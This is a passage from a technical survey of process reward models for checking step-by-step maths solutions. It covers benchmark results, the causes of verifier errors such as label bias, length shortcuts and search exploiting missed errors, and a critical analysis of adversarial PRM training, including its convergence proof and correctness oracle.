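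A different threshold might improve some of these results. When a PRM scores nearly all steps on the same side of its cutoff, its average recall is near 50%, even if wrong steps tend to get lower scores than right ones.

General-purpose models had trouble with DeltaBench too. GPT-4o averaged 49.9%, and a small Llama model accepted only 3.3% of correct steps, a smaller share than Math-Shepherd's PRM did. The adversarially trained critic that Chen and colleagues propose did best.

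The change of style also affected how useful the PRMs were for choosing solutions. With a Llama solver that writes short solutions, the PRM800K model raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 47.0% to 54.6%. With a solver distilled from R1, it lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 84.2%, while a majority vote over five solutions reached 92.2%. It raised the R1-style solver's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 53.8% to 63.3%, but that is only about three more problems out of thirty.

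### Olympiad proofs by the strongest solvers of 2025

ProcessBench's solutions came from open models from 2024, and most of its problems have a short final answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 80 problems from recent olympiads, for which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote full solutions. Most of the problems were open-ended, with no final answer to check. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in the 200 solutions that the team kept. They marked 42% of the steps wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were right throughout.

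Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored a first-error F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 here. Skywork's 7B PRM scored 8.4. General-purpose models ranged from 69.7 for GPT-5 to 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, which had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench.

The paper is too harsh in saying that the PRMs do significantly worse than random guessing. It defines a random guesser as one that is right on half of the flawed solutions and half of the sound ones, but these solutions have about nine steps each, so picking a step at random would find the first error less than half the time.

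The drop from 78.3 to 37.3 combines the effects of harder problems, stronger solvers and a stricter standard, under which annotators also marked a step wrong if it was true but insufficiently justified.

One comparison comes closer to isolating the solver's effect, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all attempted the same problems. The three models also served as critics, and each found mistakes most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. GPT-5 and Gemini had the most trouble finding Gemini's mistakes. A checker that copes with today's solvers may therefore miss more mistakes when better solvers arrive, even on problems of the same difficulty.

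The weaker critics failed by accepting nearly every step. The Qwen PRM seems to have done the same. The paper's averages imply that one of the model's two step-level recalls was about 90% and the other about 22%, and Qwen's PRMs have readily accepted steps on other benchmarks.

In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, Gemini showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as identical polynomials. The annotators caught the error, but a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model accepted the step. The error resembles the missing-condition errors that PRMs rarely flag on PRMBench, but here a strong solver made it on its own.

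Critics did better when they reasoned for longer. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its step-level F1 rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements barely helped the smaller gpt-oss model. An ordinary PRM outputs its score without writing anything first, so it can't reason for longer about a difficult step.

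### Prompted general models in 2026

By late 2026, a general model with a suitable prompt was a better checker than many PRMs. In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models alongside their own small verifiers. The first row below is for the verifier they trained on PRM800K.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
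| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |

The ProcessBench column shows first-error F1. The other two show balanced accuracy on whole solutions, which is the average of the share of sound solutions accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected, so guessing scores 50. The Hard2Verify column therefore can't be compared with the Qwen PRM's 37.3. Pandit and colleagues also measured that PRM's balanced accuracy on whole solutions, which was 66.8. IMO-GradingBench contains about 1,000 human-graded proofs, about 30% of them fully correct, for 30 olympiad-level problems.

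The small PRM800K model is within two points of Claude Fable 5.1 on ProcessBench, but 23 points behind on Hard2Verify and 28 points behind on IMO-GradingBench. It accepted about 79% of the IMO-GradingBench proofs. Given its balanced accuracy, that means it accepted roughly three quarters of the flawed ones. Anyone who looked only at ProcessBench would wrongly think that a small model trained on a fixed set of human labels had caught up with the best models available.

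ProcessBench may no longer be a useful test of strong models. In 2024, o1-mini averaged 87.9 on it, higher than any of the 2026 models in the table. The prompts were different, but o1-mini is unlikely to be better at maths than the newer models. The remaining disagreements between models and the benchmark's labels are probably largely due to wrong labels, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, or to different standards for how much justification a step needs.

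Progress in conventional PRMs has been slower. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) compared its new method with Qwen's 2025 PRM on ProcessBench. The new PRM was 4.2% better on the MATH problems, but Qwen's was still the strongest overall, which the paper attributes to the additional large-scale step labels Qwen's PRM had.

These results weaken the case for using a PRM to check finished solutions. General models can find errors without a purpose-built set of labelled mistakes, and on Hard2Verify the best critics were, roughly, the models best at solving hard problems. The remaining argument for a PRM is that it uses less compute than a model that reasons at length about each solution, which matters in guided search and reinforcement learning because they need scores for huge numbers of steps. A new PRM should still have to show that it beats a prompted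 general model that uses similar compute, since beating older PRMs no longer proves much.

General models are not reliable judges of advanced proofs, however. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94.0% of valid proofs but rejected only 49.0% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% and rejected 37.9%. The benchmark's stricter measure also depends on whether the critic's reasons and the location of the error match the experts'. The best model on that measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1.

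Models that were better at maths weren't always better at checking it. Claude Opus 4.8 was clearly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at writing proofs but worse at spotting bad ones.

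## Why does training on a fixed set of errors leave gaps?

A PRM can fail on new problems or a new solver's work for several reasons. Its training data may contain too few examples of some errors, or the labels may be wrong. It may have learned cues that only happen to accompany errors in that data. And when a solver uses the PRM to guide its search, it selects for errors the PRM misses. More data of the same kind fixes only some of these problems.

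### Some errors are rare in the training data

A PRM's overall miss rate is the share of errors that it accepts. This depends on the solver's mix of errors as well as on the PRM:

overall miss rate = sum over error types of (share of errors of that type × miss rate on that type)

Suppose a PRM learned from one solver's work and now has to check another's. The numbers are invented:

| Error type | PRM's miss rate | Share of old solver's errors | Share of new solver's errors |
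|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 5% | 70% | 20% |
| Misapplied rule | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Missing condition | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **12.5%** | **35.5%** |

The PRM is the same in both columns, but it misses almost three times as many of the new solver's errors as of the old solver's. A test set built from the old solver's work would not reveal this. Real PRMs have similarly uneven miss rates, as the PRMBench results for missing conditions and overconfident falsehoods showed.

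The formula may even be too optimistic, because it assumes that a missing condition is equally hard to spot whichever model leaves it out. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. The paper recommends remeasuring a checker's error rates whenever the model that writes the solutions changes.

Correct steps also far outnumber wrong ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of its solutions end in the right answer. The true imbalance is probably larger, because for most of the collection annotators stopped at the first wrong step, so each solution could supply only one. With about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, only about a tenth of the labels can mark errors, and most of the steps not labelled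 correct must be neutral.

This imbalance makes a PRM more likely to accept doubtful steps. Suppose a suspicious feature is four times as common in wrong steps as in right ones. If half of the training steps were wrong, a step with that feature would be right 20% of the time. If only a tenth were wrong, it would be right 69% of the time, and a PRM with a threshold of 0.5 would accept it. More data with the same balance wouldn't change this, but a higher threshold would. The problem matters less in best-of-N, which only compares scores.

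Agrawal and colleagues say the imbalance is why PRMs tend to accept wrong steps. Not every PRM has this tendency. In their results, GenPRM-7B accepted only 52.3% of right steps and flagged 73.9% of wrong ones.

### Search picks out the errors that the PRM misses

Even with a miss rate of 12.5%, many of the solutions the PRM accepts can be wrong. Suppose that 30% of the old solver's candidates are right, that each wrong one contains a single error, and that the PRM accepts 95% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 285 right solutions and about 88 wrong ones, so about 23% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If only the mix of errors changes, to that of the new solver, the PRM accepts about 249 wrong solutions, which is 47% of all those it accepts.

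The errors the PRM accepts are mostly of the type it detects worst. Missing conditions make up 10% of the old solver's errors but 48% of those the PRM accepts. For the new solver, they make up 50% of all errors and 85% of the accepted ones.

Harder problems make this worse. If only 5% of the candidates are right, 71% of the accepted solutions are wrong, even if the miss rate stays at 12.5%. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern when human experts reread solutions that an automatic checker had approved. On problems where the solver needed two attempts to get a solution approved, 28% of the approved solutions were wrong. The share was 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that judged the solutions found far fewer mistakes, and neither put the share above 24.4%.

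Sampling more solutions doesn't solve the problem. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this for code checked by unit tests. Resampling doesn't change the chance that a wrong program passes the tests, and this limits the accuracy that resampling can reach.

Agrawal and colleagues derive the limit for best-of-N with a reward model that simply accepts or rejects each solution. Let p be the share of candidates that are right and α the share of wrong candidates that the model accepts. If it accepts every right candidate, then with enough samples its accuracy approaches:

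p ÷ (p + (1 − p)α)

In the example, this is 77% for the old solver and 55% for the new one. Both are much better than the 30% from a single solution, but extra samples can't raise them further.

If a model accepts some wrong solutions, rejecting right ones lowers the limit on accuracy. For example, if it accepts 12.5% of the wrong solutions, also rejecting half of the right ones lowers the limit from 77% to 63%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that accepting wrong solutions limits accuracy, whereas rejecting right ones only slows the search down, but the second part is true only if the model never accepts a wrong solution.

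Rejecting good steps does more damage in guided search. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) trained PRMs on Math-Shepherd's labels and compared guided search with plain sampling. They counted a problem as solved if any returned solution was right. On MATH problems of medium difficulty, guided search had a 12.1% advantage when each method returned one solution, but a 42.5% disadvantage when each returned 32.

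Unfamiliar problems explain little of this decline. When Yu and colleagues left the hardest level of MATH out of training, the disadvantage on that level with 32 solutions grew only from 37.8% to 39.1%. Their measure favours plain sampling, since it ignores the work of finding the right solution among the 32.

Most PRMs give graded scores, and best-of-N takes the highest. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that accuracy can then rise at first and later fall as N grows. Suppose that right solutions score higher on average, but wrong ones have more widely spread scores. In a small sample, the top score will usually belong to a right solution. In a very large one, it will usually belong to a wrong solution from the far end of the wider spread. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the best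 wrong score catches up with the best right score at roughly this number of samples:

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² ÷ (2(σw − σc)²)]

Here μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, with c for correct solutions and w for wrong ones. If correct solutions score 2 points higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct solutions and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 3,000. Raising the standard deviation for wrong solutions to 1.6 cuts n* to about 260.

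Yano and colleagues used reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and solver. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones were often more spread out. These reward models scored whole responses, so the result may not apply to PRMs. The decline also isn't inevitable, since Lightman and colleagues' PRM kept increasing its lead over majority voting as they sampled more solutions.

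### Monte Carlo labels measure the wrong thing

Monte Carlo labelling can mark a wrong step as correct if a strong model goes on to fix the error, and a correct step as wrong if a weak model can't finish the solution. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for both effects by comparing Monte Carlo labels with the first errors that experts had marked in ProcessBench.

Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from problems the labelling model rarely solved. With a Qwen maths model, labels that placed the error too late came mostly from problems the model usually solved, which suggests that it was repairing mistakes. With a less capable Llama model, the late labels were more evenly spread.

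*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares Monte Carlo labels from seven Qwen models with PRM800K's human labels and finds that they agree on only 61% to 67% of steps. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a maths model with 1.5 billion. Math-Shepherd's labels reached 86% agreement, but on a small sample of GSM8K's easier problems. Discounting continuations that explicitly corrected the step raised agreement to between 67% and 71%, so these corrections probably cause only part of the disagreement.

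Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on different sets of labels to see how much the labels matter. The table shows each PRM's first-error F1 on ProcessBench.

| Labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
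| Language model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because the solutions are the same and only the labels differ. Monte Carlo labels were 13 points better on GSM8K but 20 points worse on OlympiadBench and 16 worse on Omni-MATH. Human labels did best overall, with less than a third as many samples. Some of that lead may be due to the solutions rather than the labels, since PRM800K consists largely of convincing mistakes.

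The bias is clearest in solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. ProcessBench has 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for the one trained on PRM800K. This is consistent with Monte Carlo labelling having trained the PRM to accept a step as long as the final answer is right.

The PRMs got worse as Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight continuations to succeed before labelling a step correct. A stricter cutoff means fewer wrong steps are labelled correct, but more correct steps are labelled wrong.

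*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a step as wrong if the chance of success after it is no more than half the chance from the question alone. The paper weights the continuations by their likelihood, but simple counts are enough to illustrate the method.

In the earlier problem of solving x(x − 3) = 2x, one of eight continuations recovered from dividing by x, so the step's hard label was 1. If six of eight attempts succeed from the question alone, the ratio of the success rates is (1/8) ÷ (6/8) = 0.17, and the step correctly counts as wrong. But if the question asks only for the largest x, dividing by x doesn't reduce the chance of success, so this method misses the error too.

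### The PRM may learn the wrong cues

Even with perfect labels, a PRM can learn to detect something that only correlates with errors. Suppose the solver in its training data writes long correct steps and short incorrect ones. The PRM could then do well by giving short steps low scores. It would do equally well on a test set from the same solver, but it would give high scores to long, incorrect steps from a different solver.

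In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this kind of length bias. When a language model lengthened steps without changing their meaning or correctness, the PRM's scores rose. They then trained a PRM with a correction for length and used it to choose from 16 solutions generated by a large Llama model. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 44.8% to 49.2%.

When Zheng, Zhu and colleagues applied a version of their correction to a Qwen PRM, accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 45.0% to 49.0%. The correction may help partly because shorter solutions are more often right, whether or not the PRM favours long ones. The direct test, which changes only the wording, is better evidence of a shortcut.

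A PRM may also give too much weight to the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd's PRM, Skywork's 7B PRM and two others each gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score decides which solution is chosen, these PRMs often work much like ORMs.

Xu and colleagues found another sign that PRMs can work without much of the reasoning. Using a small Skywork PRM to choose from 16 solutions by a Qwen solver raised average accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5%. When they hid the first half of each solution from the PRM, accuracy was still 65.5%. The gains are small, so the exact proportion that remained means little, but the PRM was evidently still useful for choosing solutions without the steps where many of the errors began.

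Agrawal and colleagues warn that errors a model inserts on purpose may leave superficial traces, which a PRM can learn to detect instead of the errors themselves. The PRMBench solution containing a comment on its own mistake is an obvious example. A PRM trained on many solutions like that could learn to flag the comment and still miss the same error in a real solution.

### How much would more data help?

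Labelling more solutions from the same solver helps with errors it makes occasionally. If a type of error accounts for 1% of its mistakes, 1,000 labelled mistakes will contain about 10 examples and 100,000 will contain about 1,000. Labelling more of its solutions won't help with types of error it never makes.

More data also won't correct a consistent bias in the labels. In the "largest x" problem, the bad division still leads to the right answer, however many continuations the solver writes. The PRM would also keep relying on any shortcut it had learned, because the same cue would accompany errors in the new data. If the PRM missed fewer errors, it would accept fewer wrong solutions, but a search would still favour the errors it missed.

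Experiments with better labels support this. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the language model judge agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the 860,000 samples, but the resulting PRM found errors much better than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

Sun and colleagues got good results from only 50,000 labelled steps. They used PRMs to choose among 128 solutions by a Gemma model, and theirs beat PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd data at every size they tested. PRMs trained on PRM800K did better only with more than 500,000 steps. Better labels may not fully explain the result, because the 50,000 steps also came from three solvers and included about equal numbers of right and wrong steps. The test also measured how well the PRMs chose solutions, not how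 well they found errors.

The amount of training data may still matter. In Zhang and colleagues' table, the PRM trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo samples scored 11 points higher than the one trained on Math-Shepherd's 440,000. The two datasets also used different solvers and problems, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference came from size.

### Choosing harder mistakes to label

Lightman and colleagues mostly had their annotators label convincing mistakes, because random samples contain many obvious ones that a PRM already catches. Human labels were too expensive to test this approach fully, so they ran a smaller experiment in which their best PRM supplied the labels instead.

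"Let's Verify Step by Step" first trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. For 80% of the new training set, it took the highest-scoring solutions with wrong final answers. The other 20% were the highest-scoring solutions left over, whether right or wrong. The large PRM labelled all of these, and a new small PRM learned from the labels.

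Lightman and colleagues estimate that this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions. They based the estimate on how quickly accuracy improved as the training set grew, with each PRM choosing from 500 solutions. The PRM trained on the largest set, which had 200 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted. They attribute this to 200 being a large share of the 1,000 solutions available, which leaves less to gain from being selective.

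They also tried retraining the selecting PRM between rounds so that it would keep finding mistakes that fooled the latest version. But training became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting PRMs were no better.

Active selection directly addresses the way search exploits a PRM, because it picks out for labelling the wrong solutions that a search would tend to choose. However, the estimate of 2.6 is weak evidence of generalisation, since the test used MATH problems and solutions from the same solver. Because the method prefers wrong final answers, it will also seldom pick a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step. And it can only choose from mistakes the solver has already made. If none of the 1,000 solutions omits the case x = 0, the PRM won't get an example of that error.

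## How does adversarial training of a step-level reward model work?

In adversarial training, a second model, the generator, writes new mistakes, so training doesn't depend on a solver making them. The generator earns a reward when the reward model accepts a mistake as correct. Once the reward model catches one kind of mistake, the generator has to produce another kind to keep earning rewards, so the training data keeps changing.

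### Adversarial training before PRMs

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network produces fake photographs, for example, while another learns to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) applies this to reasoning by training a model to distinguish a solver's work from reference solutions. But a solver's reasoning can differ from the reference and still be right. A model that generates mistakes also needs some check that its steps are wrong, because otherwise it could succeed by writing correct ones.

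For outcome reward models, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement between two reward models as the check. Their generator learns to maximise

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is usually greater than 1. R₁ also has to be higher than the average for ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues keep the responses with unusually strong disagreement and pair each with a good ordinary response, which they mark as the better one. They add about 1,000 pairs to the training data, retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Some of the responses that earned high scores from well-known reward models had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

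Disagreement between the two reward models is a useful sign of low quality only when it is large. Its correlation with quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses from the generator. Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that both models miss, such as a missing condition that two PRMs trained on PRM800K might both overlook.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for responses that the reward model misjudges, without training a generator against it. They start with a model that writes good responses and, from its most likely next tokens, pick those that lower the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. This should produce good responses with low scores. With a model that writes bad responses, they pick tokens that raise the score, then retrain the reward model on the cases from both models that it ranks wrongly.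 They label each response good or bad according to which model wrote it. These labels would be unreliable for maths steps, because even a good solver writes wrong ones.

### One round of APRM

Juneja and colleagues call their method Adversarially Trained PRMs, or APRM. Their generator and PRM both start from the same Llama model with eight billion parameters. The problems come from the training part of MATH, which includes worked solutions. Each round has four stages:

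1. The generator takes a correct step from a worked solution (the gold step) and rewrites it.
2. The correctness oracle, an automatic procedure, compares the new step with the gold step and labels it right or wrong.
3. The PRM sees the question, the solution so far and the new step, and gives its own verdict.
4. Both models receive a reward.

| Oracle's label | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
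|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Right | Right | −1 | +1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Juneja and colleagues illustrate the process with a problem about a die whose faces are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double. If it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the chance that the second roll is a 2.

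An odd first roll has a probability of 1/3 and changes the faces to 2, 2, 6, 4, 6 and 8, so the chance of a 2 is then 1/3. An even first roll has a probability of 2/3 and changes them to 1, 1, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the chance is 1/6. The answer is therefore

(1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9

After 500 training steps, the generator miscounts the odd and even faces. After 1,000, it doubles every face when only the odd ones should change. After 3,000, it works out both cases correctly but takes a plain average of 1/3 and 1/6, which gives 1/4. The arithmetic is right, so the PRM has to detect that the two cases aren't equally likely to catch the error. This is only one problem, and Juneja and colleagues don't measure whether the generator's errors become subtler in general.

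### What the rewards encourage

When the generator writes a wrong step, the two models' rewards are directly opposed, since the PRM's reward is 1 minus twice the generator's. The generator loses a point for a correct step however the PRM judges it, so the rewards are not opposed in that case. This is why Juneja and colleagues describe the game as general-sum rather than zero-sum.

Let w be the chance that the oracle labels a new step wrong, and f the chance that the PRM accepts a step with that label. The generator's expected reward is

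wf − (1 − w)

The generator gets a reward of 0 for an error that the PRM always catches. A subtler edit that the PRM accepts half the time has an average reward above 0 only if the oracle labels it as wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The reward therefore discourages edits that might turn out to be correct, even though some would make excellent training examples.

These rewards don't guarantee a useful PRM. If the generator always writes wrong steps and the PRM rejects every step, neither can increase its reward by changing its behaviour alone. The PRM already earns the maximum reward, and the generator would earn less by writing a correct step. But this PRM would also reject every correct step that a solver wrote.

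Juneja and colleagues discourage the PRM from rejecting every step by making half of its training examples gold steps and the other half wrong steps from the generator. Rejecting everything would then score an average of 0. The wrong steps come from earlier versions of the generator as well as the current one. Otherwise, the PRM might lose its ability to detect a simple miscount once the generator started making other errors.

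People wrote the gold steps in the mix and a Llama model wrote the wrong ones, so the PRM could learn to recognise the style of writing instead of the error. This cue would no longer help in use, when a language model writes the right steps too. Adding correct steps written by the generator would make the shortcut less useful, but the mix Juneja and colleagues describe doesn't include any.

### Keeping the training stable

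Juneja and colleagues add two terms to each model's expected reward. If U is the expected reward, π is the model's current strategy and π₀ is its strategy before adversarial training, then each model tries to maximise

U − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀) + c × H(π)

The strategy is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. The formula penalises moving these probabilities far from their starting values, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), and rewards varied outputs, as measured by the entropy H. The coefficients τ and c are both 0.01.

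One aim is to stop the generator from repeating a few successful errors. Juneja and colleagues prove that its best strategy gives every possible step a probability above zero, but that probability can be tiny. Against a fixed PRM, with both coefficients at 0.01, the best strategy gives a step a probability proportional to

√(starting probability) × e^(50 × expected reward)

Suppose two errors start out equally likely and the oracle always labels both wrong, but the PRM accepts one 20 percentage points more often. The generator's best strategy would then be to write that error about 22,000 times as often as the other. Real training may stop far short of this, but the proof gives little information about how varied the errors will be.

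Adversarial training can also go round in circles, with each model undoing the other's progress. APRM tries to prevent this with optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which changes the models' parameters z as follows:

z(t+1) = z(t) − η × [2F(z(t)) − F(z(t−1))]

F combines the gradients of the two models' losses, and η is the learning rate. An ordinary update would use only F(z(t)). The optimistic update also uses the change in F since the previous update, so it starts to change direction earlier.

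A simple game shows the difference between ordinary and optimistic updates. One player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary updates spiral outwards and are 1.64 units from the equilibrium after 100 steps, while optimistic updates spiral inwards and are 0.61 units away.

APRM combines this rule with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It updates one model five times while the other stays fixed, then switches.

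### Why the convergence theorem doesn't settle the matter

Juneja and colleagues show that their regularised game has at least one Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. This result is fairly standard, because there are only finitely many possible steps up to a given length and the expected rewards vary smoothly with the players' probabilities.

Their stronger theorem states that optimistic updates converge to a unique equilibrium z* at a linear rate:

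‖z(t) − z*‖² ≤ Cρᵗ, for some constants C > 0 and 0 < ρ < 1

For example, if ρ were 0.9, this upper limit on the squared distance would fall by 10% with each update. The theorem requires F to be strongly monotone, which means that for some μ > 0 and any two points x and y,

⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ μ‖x − y‖²

Roughly, if two copies of the game started from different points, small updates would bring them closer together.

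The proof has a gap. The added terms make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy, so each player has a single best reply to whatever the other does. Juneja and colleagues infer from this concavity that the game is strongly monotone, but that doesn't follow. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) notes that not every concave game is monotone.

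As a counterexample, suppose one player chooses x to maximise 4xy − x² and the other chooses y to maximise 4xy − y². Each objective is strongly concave in that player's own choice, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. But the best reply to y = 0.1 is x = 0.2, the best reply to that is y = 0.4, and each further reply is double the last. If both players start at 0.1, gradient updates, optimistic or not, move them away from the equilibrium.

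Convergence is more likely for APRM than in this example, because APRM's models mostly oppose each other, whereas the players here push each other in the same direction. A proof would still need to show that the added terms are strong enough to control the rest of the interaction. Their coefficients are only 0.01, while the rewards range from −1 to +1.

The theorem also requires a limit on how fast F can change. The gradients of the added terms can change arbitrarily fast as probabilities approach zero, so the proof would need a positive lower bound on the probabilities.

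Even a complete proof wouldn't show that the training reaches an equilibrium. The argument applies to players who can set their probabilities freely, but training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and an objective that is concave in the probabilities usually isn't concave in the weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there may be no set of weights that produces the equilibrium and that gradient-based training may not find it. They add that they don't claim to have found it. Their project page leaves out this caveat and presents the convergence result as a key strength of the method.

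The training also differs from the theorem's setting because PPO estimates its gradients from small batches, here of four examples, and the models update in turn rather than simultaneously. The added terms and optimistic updates may well still help, since removing either lowered solver accuracy in Juneja and colleagues' tests, but those results don't show that the training converges.

### How the oracle decides that a step is wrong

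An equilibrium would only mean that the PRM does well against this generator, according to this oracle's labels. In the lay summary for ICML 2026, Juneja and colleagues describe the oracle as a fast set of mathematical checks that replaces human or AI judges. It first requires the new step to resemble the gold step without copying it exactly:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Length | Between half and twice that of the gold step |
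| Similarity | Between 0.5 and 0.9, according to a small sentence-embedding model |
| Edit distance | At most 0.35 |

Similarity here is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two steps. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one step into the other, usually divided by the length of the longer step.

If the new step meets these limits, the oracle checks whether its formulas are equivalent to the gold step's and give the same values at test points. It also checks for inconsistent units, theorems used when their preconditions aren't met, and illegal operations such as division by zero. Finally, it compares the names, numbers and operators in the two steps, and the roles of their variables.

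It isn't clear how the oracle combines these seven checks. The printed formula appears to count a step as wrong only if all seven are positive, so an ordinary arithmetic slip would count only if it also involved a misused theorem and a units error. Requiring just one positive check would mark some correct steps as wrong, because the check on names and numbers is positive whenever the overlap with the gold step is between 50% and 95%. The program presumably uses some other rule.

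#### Correct steps that the oracle may reject

Comparing a step with a single reference can make a valid alternative look wrong. Suppose the gold step is x² − 5x = 0 and the generator writes 5x − x² = 0. These equations have the same solutions, but if the oracle turns each into an expression by moving everything to the left, it gets x² − 5x and 5x − x². These expressions are not equivalent and their values differ at most test points, so both checks would indicate an error.

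Even a few correct steps mislabelled as wrong could matter, because the generator's reward favours them. Suppose the oracle labels 1,000 generated steps wrong, but 20 of them are actually correct. If the PRM accepts 95% of correct steps and 5% of wrong ones, it accepts 19 of the correct steps and 49 of the wrong ones. The generator earns a point for each of these 68 steps, so 28% of its successes are correct steps that the oracle mislabelled.

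These numbers are invented, but the problem would get worse as the PRM improved. If the PRM caught every real error, the generator could beat it only with valid steps that had been mislabelled as errors, and the reward would then train the PRM to reject valid mathematics. Juneja and colleagues say that their results hold when they vary the oracle's limits slightly, but they don't compare its labels with human ones.

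#### Errors that the oracle excludes

The limits on length and edit distance rule out most errors that involve a completely different approach. The similarity limit may also exclude very small errors. For example, changing a 3 to an 8 in a long sentence barely changes its embedding, so the similarity could easily be above the limit of 0.9. The generator has to change the text enough to stay below that limit without exceeding the limit on edit distance.

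The published die example doesn't seem to meet the limits. The gold step has 213 characters and the final deceptive step has 382, so turning one into the other takes at least 169 insertions. Dividing by the longer length gives an edit distance of at least 0.44, well above the limit of 0.35. The deceptive step also serves a different purpose from the gold step, which only finds the probabilities of odd and even rolls. Perhaps Juneja and colleagues compared it with a later gold step that they didn't print, or showed the generator's output before the oracle had filtered it. In any case, the example doesn't show that the oracle would accept such an error.

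Errors of justification are even harder for the oracle to detect, because a step can end in a correct formula even though the argument for it is wrong. Comparing that formula with the gold formula then reveals no error. The check on preconditions is meant to catch these errors, but Juneja and colleagues don't explain how a program without a language model would do that.

This may be why the trained PRM often missed errors where a solver used a theorem without meeting its preconditions. In one case, a solver applied Jensen's inequality to a function that wasn't concave over the whole range required, although the conclusion was true. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was too small to write errors of this kind. Another possible explanation is that the generator would lose a point whenever the oracle failed to recognise such an error.

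Juneja and colleagues' other example shows how hard preconditions are to check. A solver applied the alternating series test to the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋ ÷ √n, whose signs change in blocks instead of at every term. They rightly mark this as a mistake, but say that the series converges conditionally. It diverges, because each block adds up to about +2 or −2 and so the partial sums don't approach a limit.

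### SPC tests the step on a solver

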